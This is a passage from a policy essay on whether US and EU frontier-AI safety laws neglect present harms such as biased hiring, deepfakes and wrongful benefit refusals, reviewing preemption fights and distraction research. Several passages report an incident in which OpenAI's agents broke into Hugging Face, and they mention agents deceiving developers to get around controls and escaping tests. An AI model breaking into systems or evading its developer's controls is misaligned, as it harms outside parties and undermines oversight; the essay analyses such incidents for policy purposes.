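These laws are narrow on purpose. Salib, a law professor who is sceptical of most AI regulation and thinks the average AI bill is badly written, defends RAISE because it would burden only companies that can afford to comply. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Congressman Scott Franklin, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, also presents its focus on a handful of companies as an advantage. Critics could reply that other laws should then cover everyone else.

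### Five harms and the laws that reach them

None of the following harms would normally count as a catastrophe under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but other laws cover all of them to some extent.

| Harm | Why it falls outside the definition | Other law | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | No deaths, no property damage, and rejecting applicants isn't a listed act | Discrimination law everywhere in the US, plus AI hiring rules in Illinois and California | Applicants in many places needn't learn that software rejected them |
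| Chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide | One death, and encouragement isn't a listed act | Ordinary liability, and companion-chatbot laws in states such as California and New York | Proof of causation, and equal protection across states |
| Sexual deepfakes | Neither physical injury nor property damage | The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act and laws in nearly all states | Mostly enforcement, since images spread faster than platforms remove them |
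| Wrongful benefit refusal | No listed act, and thousands of separate decisions | Appeals against the agency; data protection law in Europe | In much of the US, any rule specific to automated refusals |
| AI agent that breaks into an outside company | A listed act, but the damage is usually far below $1 billion | Computer-crime and liability law | A clear rule on who pays when nobody intended the break-in |

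Lowering the threshold wouldn't be enough to cover the hiring tool. Suppose a screening program wrongly rejects 100,000 older applicants and each loses $20,000 in pay. The total is $2 billion, twice the threshold. But lost pay is hardly damage to property, the rejections happen one at a time, and the program hasn't helped with a weapon, attacked anyone or escaped its developer's control. The program may well run on a frontier model, so it isn't necessarily excluded because of its size.

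The suicide case is less clear. SB 53 requires developers to report "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", and one death is enough. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot is out of control if it breaks its developer's rules and encourages a child to commit suicide. The argument would probably fail, because the phrase appears alongside provisions on stolen models and models that deceive their developers. Even if it succeeded, the developer would only have to file a report, which the public has no right to see. The family would still have to sue under other law to get any remedy.

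A cyberattack without human oversight, the case AI safety researchers worry about most, comes closest to the definition. It is one of the listed acts, but it also has to put more than 50 people or $1 billion at risk. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading labs have disclosed has caused such damage or widespread deaths. OpenAI might still have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face as a critical safety incident, but only if its agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

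The definitions therefore leave out both the smaller harms that worry the critics and those that worry safety researchers. Lowering the thresholds would cover the case of the rogue agent but not that of the job applicant, so the critics are right that these statutes aren't designed to protect the people they worry about.

Existing law doesn't deal easily with the agent either. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) compared the agent's actions to a string of white-collar felonies and criticized the country for treating them as a mistake to learn from. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, and the case will test how far current law goes. Two bills, one written by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and the other by Trahan, would settle part of the question by letting people sue over hacking by AI agents.

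Federal law does cover sexual deepfakes, which are a present harm. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them when victims ask. Congress passed this law in 2025 but has not yet passed any of the frontier safety bills, which is evidence against the claim that legislators see only speculative harms.

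The law covers the wrongful benefit refusal least well. A claimant can appeal, but an appeal corrects only one decision and leaves the software in use. European data protection law gives people some rights against fully automated decisions, such as the right to human review. These rights may not apply if an official really considers each case, and an agency may claim that this happens when the official merely clicks a button.

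### One statute or the whole body of law?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act each contain a clause that leaves all duties and rights under other laws in place, so nobody loses a discrimination claim because California regulates frontier models. If present harms are left uncovered, it must be because legislatures have failed to pass other laws that address them.

States enacted almost 150 AI laws in 2025, by Curl and Rozenshtein's count. If the California and New York frontier laws are the only two about catastrophe, they make up a little over 1% of the total. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, counted 131 laws out of 1,134 bills. The counts presumably differ because they define AI bills differently, but the share is similar either way. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the RAISE Act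 as unlike most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

These and earlier laws address harms similar to those on the critics' list. More than half the states ban deceptive AI-generated campaign media or require labels on it, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. California has extended its privacy law to personal information that AI systems output, and Tennessee has given artists rights over AI copies of their voices. Curl and Rozenshtein also describe an Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring and California regulations on automated employment systems.

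The legislatures that passed frontier laws also passed other AI laws. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in the same season as SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). New York also passed rules on chatbots and on disclosing synthetic media in 2025, MultiState reports. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, after CCIA asked him to veto it.

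However, the number of laws is a poor measure of how well they protect people, because one law may ban a practice while another may only commission a study. Federal courts have blocked the election deepfake laws of Hawaii and California because the laws might suppress parody and satire. Virginia's governor vetoed a discrimination bill similar to Colorado's. Massachusetts is one of the few states that restrict police use of facial recognition, so the woman in the shoplifting example might have some protection in Boston but none in many other cities.

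Older laws sometimes address present harms better than new ones. Clearview AI, which collected billions of photos from the internet for facial recognition, agreed to pay $50 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that it broke privacy laws in Illinois and several other states. Illinois didn't need to define AI, because its law is about collecting people's biometric data.

The count therefore shows that legislators have not ignored present harms in general, but a narrower criticism is still valid. Protection depends heavily on where people live, and it is much better for people shown in fake nude images than for people whom software has refused a job or a benefit. Requiring disclosure of automated decisions would help those rejected applicants more than any change to SB 53 would.

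### Delay in Europe

The critics' strongest evidence comes from places that passed laws against discrimination and then retreated from them. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, including those that affect jobs and public benefits. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for most systems and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Its power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models still began in August 2026 as planned. The EU can therefore already act against the developer of a frontier model, while a European who thinks a hiring tool is biased must wait until December 2027 for the duties designed for that problem.

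That is the order of priorities the critics complain about, but fear of catastrophe may not have caused it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year delay to both the general-purpose and the high-risk rules. When the European Commission proposed the postponement, it pointed to the unfinished technical standards for high-risk systems, which companies need in order to show that they comply. The high-risk rules also have many more opponents, because they cover thousands of firms while the general-purpose rules cover a few large developers. That alone may make rules against present harms easier to delay.

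The same amendment added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI systems that make images of child abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. This doesn't help the rejected applicant, but it means the EU was adding protection against one present harm while postponing protection against others. The AI Act's earlier bans also stayed in force, including the one on using AI to exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability.

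### What happened in Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the most ambitious US law against algorithmic discrimination. It would have required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from such discrimination. The state delayed the start to June 2026, then replaced the act before it could apply. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on telling people that AI is in use. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

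The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the original act, and Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason, since the state had already been delaying the law. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC answered that the commission has no authority to do this.

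This is a loss for the people the critics want to protect, but it was caused by a company and an administration that opposed the rules, not by campaigners who wanted the state to work on extinction risk instead. It is awkward for the safety movement that Musk backed the 2023 pause letter and his company then went to court against a law on discrimination. Critics who suspect executives' motives can reasonably cite him, but his conduct is weak evidence of what AI safety groups want.

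The notice required by the new law might still help an applicant, because once she knows that software assessed her, she can ask a lawyer about it. Under the old act, she might never have seen the company's impact assessment. But with only a notice, she has to find the evidence of bias herself, and the old duty of care would have put more of that work on the company.

### Would federal law wipe out the state laws?

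Preemption could do more damage than either retreat, because one act of Congress could remove protections in every state. The Trump administration has pressed for it repeatedly. In 2025 its allies tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

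Industry wants a single set of rules too. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The group's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He points to online safety laws that require companies to verify ages while limiting the personal data they can use to do it.

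The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and would have kept their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. As written, the draft would therefore have blocked the state laws on catastrophic risk but left most of the laws against present harms in place.

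But Trahan's office named two other California laws that the draft would override, wholly or in part. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other deals with watermarks for AI-generated content. Critics such as Gebru and Bender have asked for both since 2023, so the draft would have removed or weakened some of the few measures they wanted that a state had enacted.

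Development is also hard to separate from use. A state that orders employers to check their hiring software for bias is regulating its use. If the state orders the supplier to check the software before selling it, a court might call that regulating development. Colorado's original act put duties on developers. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the provision in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

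Safety groups were among the loudest opponents. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that exists to prevent AI disasters, liked the draft's focus on catastrophe and loss of control. He still opposed preemption, partly because states had done far more than the draft on child safety and consumer protection. That reason is close to the critics' complaint that frontier AI laws overlook present harms.

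Salib had argued against preemption a year earlier for a different reason. Because the Trump administration opposed AI safety rules, he expected a ban on state laws to leave the country with no law against AI catastrophes. He also thought states could limit the patchwork of state laws that companies fear by copying one another, as New York largely did with California's law.

Safety advocates don't all take the same side, though. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, welcomed the FRONTIER Act and asked mainly for the government to be able to step in earlier. Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-minded developer, has its own draft that would override some state laws. Those laws cover risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, not discrimination or deepfakes.

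The FRONTIER Act as introduced is close to Anthropic's draft in this respect. It would stop states from adding duties for developers in the same three areas, but it expressly exempts general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and the conditions states set when they buy software. Under the last exemption, a state could demand evidence of accuracy before buying a program to assess benefit claims. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to go further and match the strongest protections any state has passed.

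In November Trahan proposed to turn the federal ceiling into a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new Democratic majorities improve the chances of a floor, but Trump could veto it. Somebody would also have to decide which of two laws is stricter when one requires more audits and the other requires faster reports.

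A 2026 bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, addressed both concerns. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, as well as child protection plans for chatbots with at least a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which failed in the Senate. Fiefia plans to bring it back. If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act first, Utah would probably keep the child protection plans but lose most of the rules on catastrophic risk.

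## Does concern about catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Legislatures have passed laws on both kinds of harm, but they might have done more for rejected job applicants if nobody had warned them about extinction. The claim about attention is harder to check than the claim about scope, because a statute doesn't show what legislators would otherwise have worked on.

Critics were still making this claim in late 2026. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that stories of catastrophe obscure conflicts over electricity, water, labour and data. It lists recent headlines, such as one warning that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade, to show how prominent the theme has become. The list does show that, but it doesn't show whether newspapers would otherwise have covered those conflicts more.

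### The distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy while they call for self-regulation. It lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks. And it leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.
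3. So talk of existential risk distracts from the harms AI does today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the group has some stake in the answer.

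They accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they think ChatGPT is a better explanation, since it both attracted investors and made people worry about where AI was heading. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that executives are prominent in policy debates, but so are academics and campaigners, many of whom signed the 2023 extinction statement. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries were also influential, and they usually played down risks. Swoboda and colleagues concede that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but they blame the profit motive for this.

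They found little evidence that companies frame the debate around future risks. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. In the same year, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. A company that wanted everyone to talk about danger would have little reason to do this. This part of the reply is now out of date, because companies do a good deal to turn the debate towards future systems. By autumn 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly discussing whether to slow AI development.

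As for politicians, Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as harmful. Joe Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. This evidence is dated too, because Newsom signed SB 53 a year later and Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order. But California passed many other AI laws alongside SB 53, so the general point still holds.

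They object to the second premise because they think attention isn't always zero-sum. Someone who worries about a very large risk may look into many ways it could come about, including some that involve present harms. They admit there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased or abusive material from training data might help with present harms but do little about existential ones.

Swoboda and colleagues show that the argument is weak as they state it, but a critic could state a stronger version. Their first premise requires all four effects, when one that distracts from present harms would be enough. A critic could accept everything they say about investment and executives and still claim that a committee that spends the spring on superintelligence won't get to software used in hiring until autumn. Philosophical analysis can't settle that claim, because it depends on how committees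 use their time.

### What doomsday headlines do to readers

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In three online experiments in 2024, they tested what they call the distraction hypothesis on 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

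Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The February study asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

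The table gives the average change in ratings, in points, among people who read the existential headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
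| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading the existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If it had also made them less worried about bias or job losses, the numbers in the other rows would be consistently negative, but only one row's are. In May, readers of these headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction (an adjusted *P* of 0.051, where the usual limit is 0.05). It didn't recur in June. The plain average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so any effect is probably small.

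In June, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, so they did not believe that only extinction matters.

Some commentators have read too much into this. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* says that Hoes checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

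The experiments have several limits. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They read five headlines once, which is different from reading such stories for years. Hoes and Gilardi also measured willingness to sign a petition and support for AI policies, both closer to political action, but the main text of their article gives no results for either.

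A more important limit is that the existential headlines didn't take the place of other news. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has less room for a story about wrongful arrests, so its readers may never hear about the arrests. The experiment shows that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about harms they already know of. To measure the effect of missing stories about present harms, researchers would need to compare the people who read about extinction with the group that read about immediate harms.

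### Attention and money in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their other evidence from a 2023 review by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. Interest in existential risk had jumped that spring, after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Grunewald looked at policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants to see whether attention to present harms fell afterwards, and at the environmental movement for comparison.

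Biden's executive order, which Joy Buolamwini called "quite comprehensive", was the main policy evidence that concern about catastrophe had not crowded out present harms. But three of the four roundtables on risk at the UK's AI Safety Summit were about subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but thought it natural for an international summit to discuss global dangers and leave the rest to national governments.

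Searches for most critics and their organisations held steady or rose. Grunewald also estimated how searches for existential risk affected searches for other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero. When interest in existential risk was one standard deviation higher, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League was about 0.3 standard deviations higher, and interest in copyright was about 0.3 standard deviations lower. The copyright result doesn't mean much, because copyright covers far more than AI. Grunewald also admitted that the model probably left out relevant causes.

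The grants are more persuasive evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after interest in extinction risk surged, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. The foundation's support for Timnit Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

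Grunewald concluded that concern about existential risk had not so far reduced attention to present harms, but called each piece of evidence weak on its own. The period studied was also short, and foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of the grants may reflect priorities from before the surge. The critics' organisations might also have received even more funding without the talk of extinction. There is little later evidence on research funding.

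### News coverage and government documents since then

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language news articles that reported negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. It used a language model to sort the effects into categories. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of the articles, discrimination and bias in 13%, and economic risks, such as job losses, in about 25%. Environmental risks, which many critics care about, appeared in only 1.9%.

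These figures don't fit the idea that doomsday stories had come to dominate the news, but they are rough. The researchers couldn't retrieve most of the articles they identified, often because of paywalls, and about 15% of the effects in a sample they checked were plainly in the wrong category. The share of articles also doesn't show which stories made the front page. The data ends almost two years before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, and coverage in autumn 2026 may have been very different.

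*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, covers six countries and uses different categories. Among American outlets, those rated right-biased gave the most coverage to discrimination and toxic content, which appeared in 36% of their articles, compared with 25% for left-biased outlets. But many of their stories were about bias against conservatives, or about Google's Gemini depicting America's founders as people of colour. Left-biased outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminates against applicants of colour and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman, Porcha Woodruff, after a false facial recognition match. Attention to discrimination can therefore rise without helping the people the critics have in mind.

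Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to a measurement for governments in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They examined 684 federal documents, including bills, laws and executive orders, from January 2020 to January 2026. For each of 24 risks, they counted how many documents mentioned it and how many of those described specific measures against it. They also compared the attention each sector received with 272 experts' judgments of its vulnerability.

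Some of the results support the critics. The documents covered system security, robustness and governance failures more often than most social, economic and environmental risks. In finance, healthcare and social assistance, software can wrongly refuse somebody a loan, treatment or help. The experts considered these sectors highly vulnerable, but the documents gave them less attention than public administration and national security.

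Hung and colleagues found a preference for technical problems, such as security and robustness, over social ones. That preference might have existed even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction, so it doesn't show that concern about catastrophe pushed present harms aside. Robustness problems can cause harm now, as when a diagnostic program fails on unusual patients. The neglected risks also included those from many AI agents interacting, which worry some safety researchers.

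The study also leaves out laws that apply to everyone, such as the discrimination law behind the Workday case, so Hung and colleagues warn that a risk with little coverage may still be well regulated. The counts are also doubtful because a language model classified the documents. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, an earlier product of the same project, says that the model misapplied the term "governance failure" so badly that that risk's high ranking should be ignored. MIT also found that the model tended to count documents as covering risks they didn't really cover.

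### From public concern to committee time

Legislators may neglect a problem that voters care about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the Zurich experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show whether concern about catastrophe affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

Suppose a Senate committee has time for only one AI bill before an election. Over the summer, support for a bill on hiring software rises from 50% to 60% of voters, while support for a bill on frontier AI rises from 30% to 70%. The committee takes up the frontier AI bill, so job applicants go without the hiring bill even though surveys would show growing concern about both harms.

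Legislators also make bargains. A senator might accept the preemption of state laws in return for a federal law on frontier AI, even if she is still just as worried about discrimination. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules could look like such a trade, though business lobbying and unfinished standards explain it at least as well.

A direct test would have to measure what institutions do. For a legislature, that means counting the hours of hearings on each kind of harm, the staff who work on it, and the bills that reach a vote. For a regulator, it means counting the investigators who handle complaints about hiring software and the cases they finish. Funders would have to disclose how much they spend on each subject and what they cut to pay for it.

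Concern about catastrophe can reduce the share of attention given to present harms while increasing the total. If a committee spends 10 hours a year on AI, 6 of them on present harms, and after a public scare spends 25 hours, 10 of them on present harms, the share has fallen from 60% to 40% but the time has risen by two-thirds. A critic could cite the share, and a safety campaigner could cite the hours. Measuring the scare's effect requires an estimate of how many hours the committee would have spent on present harms without it. The scare added 4 hours if that number is 6, but removed 4 if interest in AI was growing anyway and the number is 14.

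That number is hard to estimate because events that raise fear of catastrophe usually coincide with other news about AI. In 2023 that news was the spread of ChatGPT. In September 2026 Coxon's warnings came soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and shortly before an election. American states have different deadlines for introducing bills, so researchers could compare states whose deadline fell just before a major warning with states whose deadline fell just after it. If concern about catastrophe displaces other work, the states with later deadlines should introduce fewer bills on discrimination or benefits than their past records suggest.

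Even this would miss bargains made after a bill is introduced. To find those, someone would have to compare successive drafts and ask staff why a section was removed. If negotiators repeatedly dropped protections for workers in the same weeks they added rules for frontier models, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

### Could fear of catastrophe help?

Concern about catastrophe might also make people want more AI regulation of every kind. In the February experiment, people who read the existential headlines also came to think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. The effect was smaller in June and no longer significant after the correction, so the evidence that concern about catastrophe helps in this way is weak too.

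Some campaigners think attention to present harms affects efforts to prevent catastrophe more than the reverse. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigns should concentrate on harms close to people's lives, such as a child's attachment to a chatbot or the loss of a job, and that this would create the conditions for successful regulation. CFG, one of the organisations behind the paper, says in its summary, also called *From catastrophic to concrete*, that warnings about extinction haven't produced sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect the danger to themselves.

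A British trial supports part of this. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a research group, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On its index from 0 to 100, environmental harm scored 100 and human extinction scored 14, the lowest. Over a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Politicians seem to respond differently from the public. ControlAI has persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures, largely by warning them about extinction. If such warnings affect legislators more than voters, surveys of the public are a poor way to test whether the warnings draw attention away from present harms.

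At least one group of legislators, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, took on both subjects at once. It was mostly concerned with people whom AI already affects, but it also asked for a ban on superintelligence.

Addressing present harms and catastrophic risk in the same bill can endanger both efforts when one subject attracts powerful opponents. Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah covered both child protection and catastrophic risk, and it died after the White House objected to the whole bill. The child protection measures might have passed on their own, in which case children went without them because the bill also included rules about catastrophe. But the measures might have failed anyway, since the White House has opposed many kinds of state AI laws.

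## Should the law act on harms that have not happened?

Even a legislature with time to address both present and future harms might hesitate to regulate frontier AI, because there is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the fullest version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that the published probabilities are guesses, and that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a guess it can't justify to them. They don't claim that a catastrophe is impossible.

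### Where could a probability come from?

Most estimates of risk come from counting similar events. For example, an insurer prices a driver's policy from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. Extinction caused by AI has no such record. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species and to the industrial revolution, but neither comparison helps to predict whether anybody will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused don't help much either. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's AI, not the systems people fear.

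Scientists can also calculate a risk from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate how often large ones occur. They can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture. The future of AI depends on inventions and political decisions, which no comparable theory can predict.

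Forecasters have no record of past cases and no theory to work from, so they have to use their judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

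Even the best forecasting record can't show whether somebody exaggerates very rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. A government would care a great deal whether a risk was 1% or one in a million.

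Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. This is plausible, but it doesn't give anyone a way to correct the estimates.

Surveys of experts also rely on guesses, and averaging those guesses doesn't produce a measurement. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked thousands of AI researchers about the long-term effects of AI, and in 2023 the median respondent gave about a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. The survey shows that people who know the technology are often worried, but those who replied may differ from those who didn't.

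Omaar, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a different objection in October 2024, after Governor Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill. The *Financial Times* had suggested clarifying the bill's vague rules, but Omaar replied that no redrafting would be enough, because legislators don't know how harms from AI arise and develop in the real world. Even if everyone agreed on how likely a disaster was, legislators still wouldn't know which precaution to require.

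### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to act. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they argue that a government should demand a stronger justification for a measure if it restricts people before anybody has demonstrated a harm, burdens companies that make a tool instead of the people who misuse it, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order. The Sanders–Casar pause meets at least the first two conditions, though it would go through Congress.

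Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand an attack and recover from it, than restrict the best AI models. When worms began to spread across the internet, software companies improved their products, patched them faster and paid people to report flaws, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons. These measures would also hinder an attacker who had never used AI. They think restrictions on the best models would gain a few months at most before open-weight models caught up.

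Critics warn that governments have restricted useful technologies by mistake. The US government once limited exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later withdrew most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

Resilience is a good idea, but it can also require acting without evidence of past harm. No AI-aided epidemic is known to have happened, so a law that makes companies screen DNA orders to prevent one acts on a harm that hasn't happened. Such a law is easier to justify because screening is cheap and useful in any case. So Narayanan and Kapoor object only to costly and restrictive precautions. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and rejects the idea that policymakers can separate out speculative risks and give them lower priority.

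Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that resilience requires many parts of government to cooperate, and that the US government has so far done little to cooperate in this way. A legislator who votes against restrictions because she prefers resilience may therefore end up with neither.

### When missing evidence is a reason to legislate

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a government that waits for evidence may never get it, because companies control much of it. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it.

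OpenAI was more open about the attack on Hugging Face. It let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, examine what had happened, and they published a 91-page report. But Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to disclose so much. If it had behaved as Microsoft did, legislators would know far less about the attack.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is biased toward harms that are easy to measure and harms that have happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes had made engineers less attentive to warnings.

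Their most pointed argument is that industries have often called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is only partly fair, because the tobacco industry was denying evidence that was already strong that smoking causes cancer. Nobody has comparable data on extinction from AI.

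Opponents of regulation also demand evidence when a proposed law addresses present harms, so this demand could block laws that the critics want. Casper and colleagues, for example, quote Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, who said there "hasn't been massive evidence" of discrimination by AI.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues want process rules now because they produce the evidence that everybody says is missing. Omaar's objection supports this, because if legislators don't know how AI harms arise, they could require companies to report them.

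SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly regulate process, by requiring developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report incidents. The evidence objection is therefore much weaker against these laws than against the Sanders–Casar pause. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to agree. Their 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, made reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, and they list transparency and auditing among the measures that both sides can support. But while incident reports can show how often agents escape from tests, they can't reveal the chance of an event that has never occurred.

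### How unlikely is too unlikely?

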